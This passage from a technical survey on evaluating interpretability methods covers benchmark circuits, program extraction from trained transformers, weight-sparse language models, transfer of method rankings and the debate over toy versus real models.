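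The circuit has ten components. Some are attention heads that move the numbers to the end of the prompt, and some are late MLP blocks. Others produce output that points to the right answer when the logit lens converts it into words, but the model can do without them. Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to work out each component's role, and three people then graded the agent's explanations by majority vote.

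| Language model running HyVE | Quality of notes on InterpBench models, from 0 to 1 | Correct on Llama | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

If we convert the grades to the benchmark's scale, Claude's notes on Llama score 0.90, well above its average on the benchmark. But Gemini, which wrote the best notes on the test models, wrote by far the worst on Llama, and its score fell from 0.59 to 0.20.

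Khan and colleagues found that Gemini often mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. An agent has little chance to make that mistake on the benchmark, because the questions cover only components that belong to the circuit. This is a plausible example of a test being too easy for a particular agent because it lacks redundancy.

The case study covers ten components from one circuit, so the change in ranking could be partly luck. The agent also received the list of components, as it does in the benchmark, so the case study does not test whether it could have found them. The agents are less likely to have memorized this circuit than famous ones, because the paper describing it appeared after the reported end of their training data.

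### Programs extracted from trained transformers

Huang and colleagues applied a method from work on compiled models, translation between transformers and RASP, to small networks trained in the ordinary way. The networks had learned simple tasks such as sorting, copying and finding the most frequent letter.

They first rewrite the entire network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. This program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer normalisation is treated as linear, but it is unreadable because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then use interventions to remove the parts that make no difference, and replace the remaining matrices and MLP blocks with simple operations from a library where they can.

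The method often produced a short program for networks that could handle inputs longer than any in their training data, and the four examples presented keep more than 90 per cent of the network's performance. Removing parts had little success on networks that could not handle longer inputs, even though they were of similar size.

In the program for sorting, an attention head looks for the smallest number larger than the current one, and a later step turns the result into a single choice. The program compiled by Tracr instead works out each number's position by counting. A tool trained to recognise only the compiled algorithm would have missed this other method. On the copying task, by contrast, the extracted program was the familiar induction circuit.

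These results suggest that the test models are biased in a way unrelated to their size. Every compiled or semi-synthetic model implements a short program, because its makers started from one. Such models resemble the trained networks that generalise, and they can't be used to test how a method behaves when no short program exists. Nobody knows how often language models lack a short program, though it probably varies by task.

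A method should ideally indicate when a network contains nothing simple to find. The extraction method partly does this, because its failure is visible when the program stays long or stops matching the network as it gets shorter. A benchmark could test for this by including networks that have only memorised their training data and giving credit to methods that report no compact circuit.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

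Test models would be enough for choosing a method if the methods that did best on them also did best on trained models. There is some support for this with SAEs, since the ranking of SAE types on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations matches their ranking on language models.

For circuit-finding methods, the answer depends on how they are scored. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores near the top on InterpBench, and similar methods do well on the trained models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Methods that learn masks seem to be an exception to this agreement. They are among the best in MIB, but one of them, subnetwork probing on connections, did poorly on InterpBench when Tan and colleagues based the score on true connections.

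The contradiction mostly disappears when the scores are of the same kind. MIB measures preserved behaviour in trained models, and subnetwork probing did well on that measure both there and on the InterpBench models.

This agreement concerns the score that can be computed without a known circuit. Researchers cannot check directly whether the ranking by true connections also holds for trained models. They can only look for indirect signs, such as whether a circuit predicts what a trained model will do in unusual cases.

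Earlier results on hand-analysed circuits do little to answer this question. ACDC clearly outperformed the component version of subnetwork probing on InterpBench, but it showed no clear advantage in the 2023 tests, most of which used circuits from language models. The ranking may differ between trained and semi-synthetic models, or the five circuits tested in 2023 may have been too few to reveal a difference.

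### Language models with few connections

The models discussed so far all start from either a known program or an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took an intermediate approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers to predict Python code, like any language model, but forced almost all the weights to be zero.

After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

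Nobody chooses the circuits in advance, so these models lack the kind of ground truth a compiled model has. Researchers hope the models' structure is simple enough to work out completely.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

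The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main parts and the rest of the network.

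However, the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string is only partly interpretable, and its main channels have 100 connections in total. Gao and colleagues write that concepts in the more complex circuits are often still spread across several nodes, though much less than in dense models.

The most interesting result on transfer concerns a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, so a long nested list should fall below the threshold and the model should close one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability made it too.

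Researchers used a mechanism found in a sparse model to correctly predict an error in dense models. This is better evidence than a similar benchmark score would be, because there was no particular reason to expect the error without knowing the mechanism. It does not prove that the dense models average brackets in the same way, since any signal that fades as the context grows could produce the same error.

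### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model directly to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. The training objective favored preserving the dense model's predictions when a run started in one model and switched to the other through a bridge.

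They then edited concepts in the sparse model and translated the edits to the dense model. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to its value for a single quotation mark. The translated edit made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

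Success here comes partly from the training, which forces the two models to correspond, so we can't infer from it whether a sparse model trained separately would have the same circuits as the dense one. A bridged model could still be useful as an explanation of that particular dense model, which no compiled model can be. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team has not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but do not expect to train leading models this way.

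In an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao regards having to train a special model as a drawback of the approach, not its purpose. He accepts this drawback because, with most weights at zero, one can be sure that there are no interference weights.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that setting the nodes outside a circuit to their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a stricter one. A stricter test is needed because a small, readable circuit that gets the answers right can be one of many, as in the XOR networks.

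The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. This supports the claim that the sparse models are simpler, but does not show whether a circuit extracted for one task is the right one.

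### The argument over toy models

Some researchers think the field spends too much effort on small models. In their 2023 survey *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Casper and colleagues wanted interpretability tools to be tested on practical work, such as diagnosing and fixing faults in networks of realistic size. Casper's tests with trojans planted in an image classifier followed that approach.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a related position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend working on real models, choosing measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. They do not aim for a complete account of how a network works.

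The strongest argument for this view is that circuit benchmarks have no simple alternative to compare a method with, while tests with planted behaviours do. In *Pando*, asking a model for its decision rule worked at least as well as any interpretability tool when the model had learned to answer truthfully. A method could therefore score perfectly on InterpBench and still be of no use to an auditor who can get a truthful answer by asking the model.

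Lindner and colleagues defend controlled tests by comparing interpretability research without known models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. They also see compiled models as a way to study one phenomenon at a time, and small models have the best record in this kind of study. For example, Simon and colleagues' formula for dead latents came from synthetic activations and later predicted problems in real models.

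Tasks on real models can also miss errors. If the score depends only on behaviour, it can't reveal that an explanation predicts the behaviour by the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes such a case in cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits in language models. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a model's MLP blocks, and each of its units can write to all later layers. In a small Boolean model with a known mechanism, transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step links.

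Suppose an early layer computes A from the input and a later layer computes B from A. A transcoder unit in the early layer can activate on the inputs that lead to B and write B directly. The output is right, but the explanation omits the step from A to B. Someone who relied on this explanation might wrongly expect B to remain after removing A.

On a language model, the same explanation would have matched the behaviour, and researchers would have had no reason to doubt it. The Boolean model doesn't show how often this happens in large models, but it does show what to check there. If a transcoder's explanation has no link from A to B, researchers can ablate A in the original model and see whether B changes.
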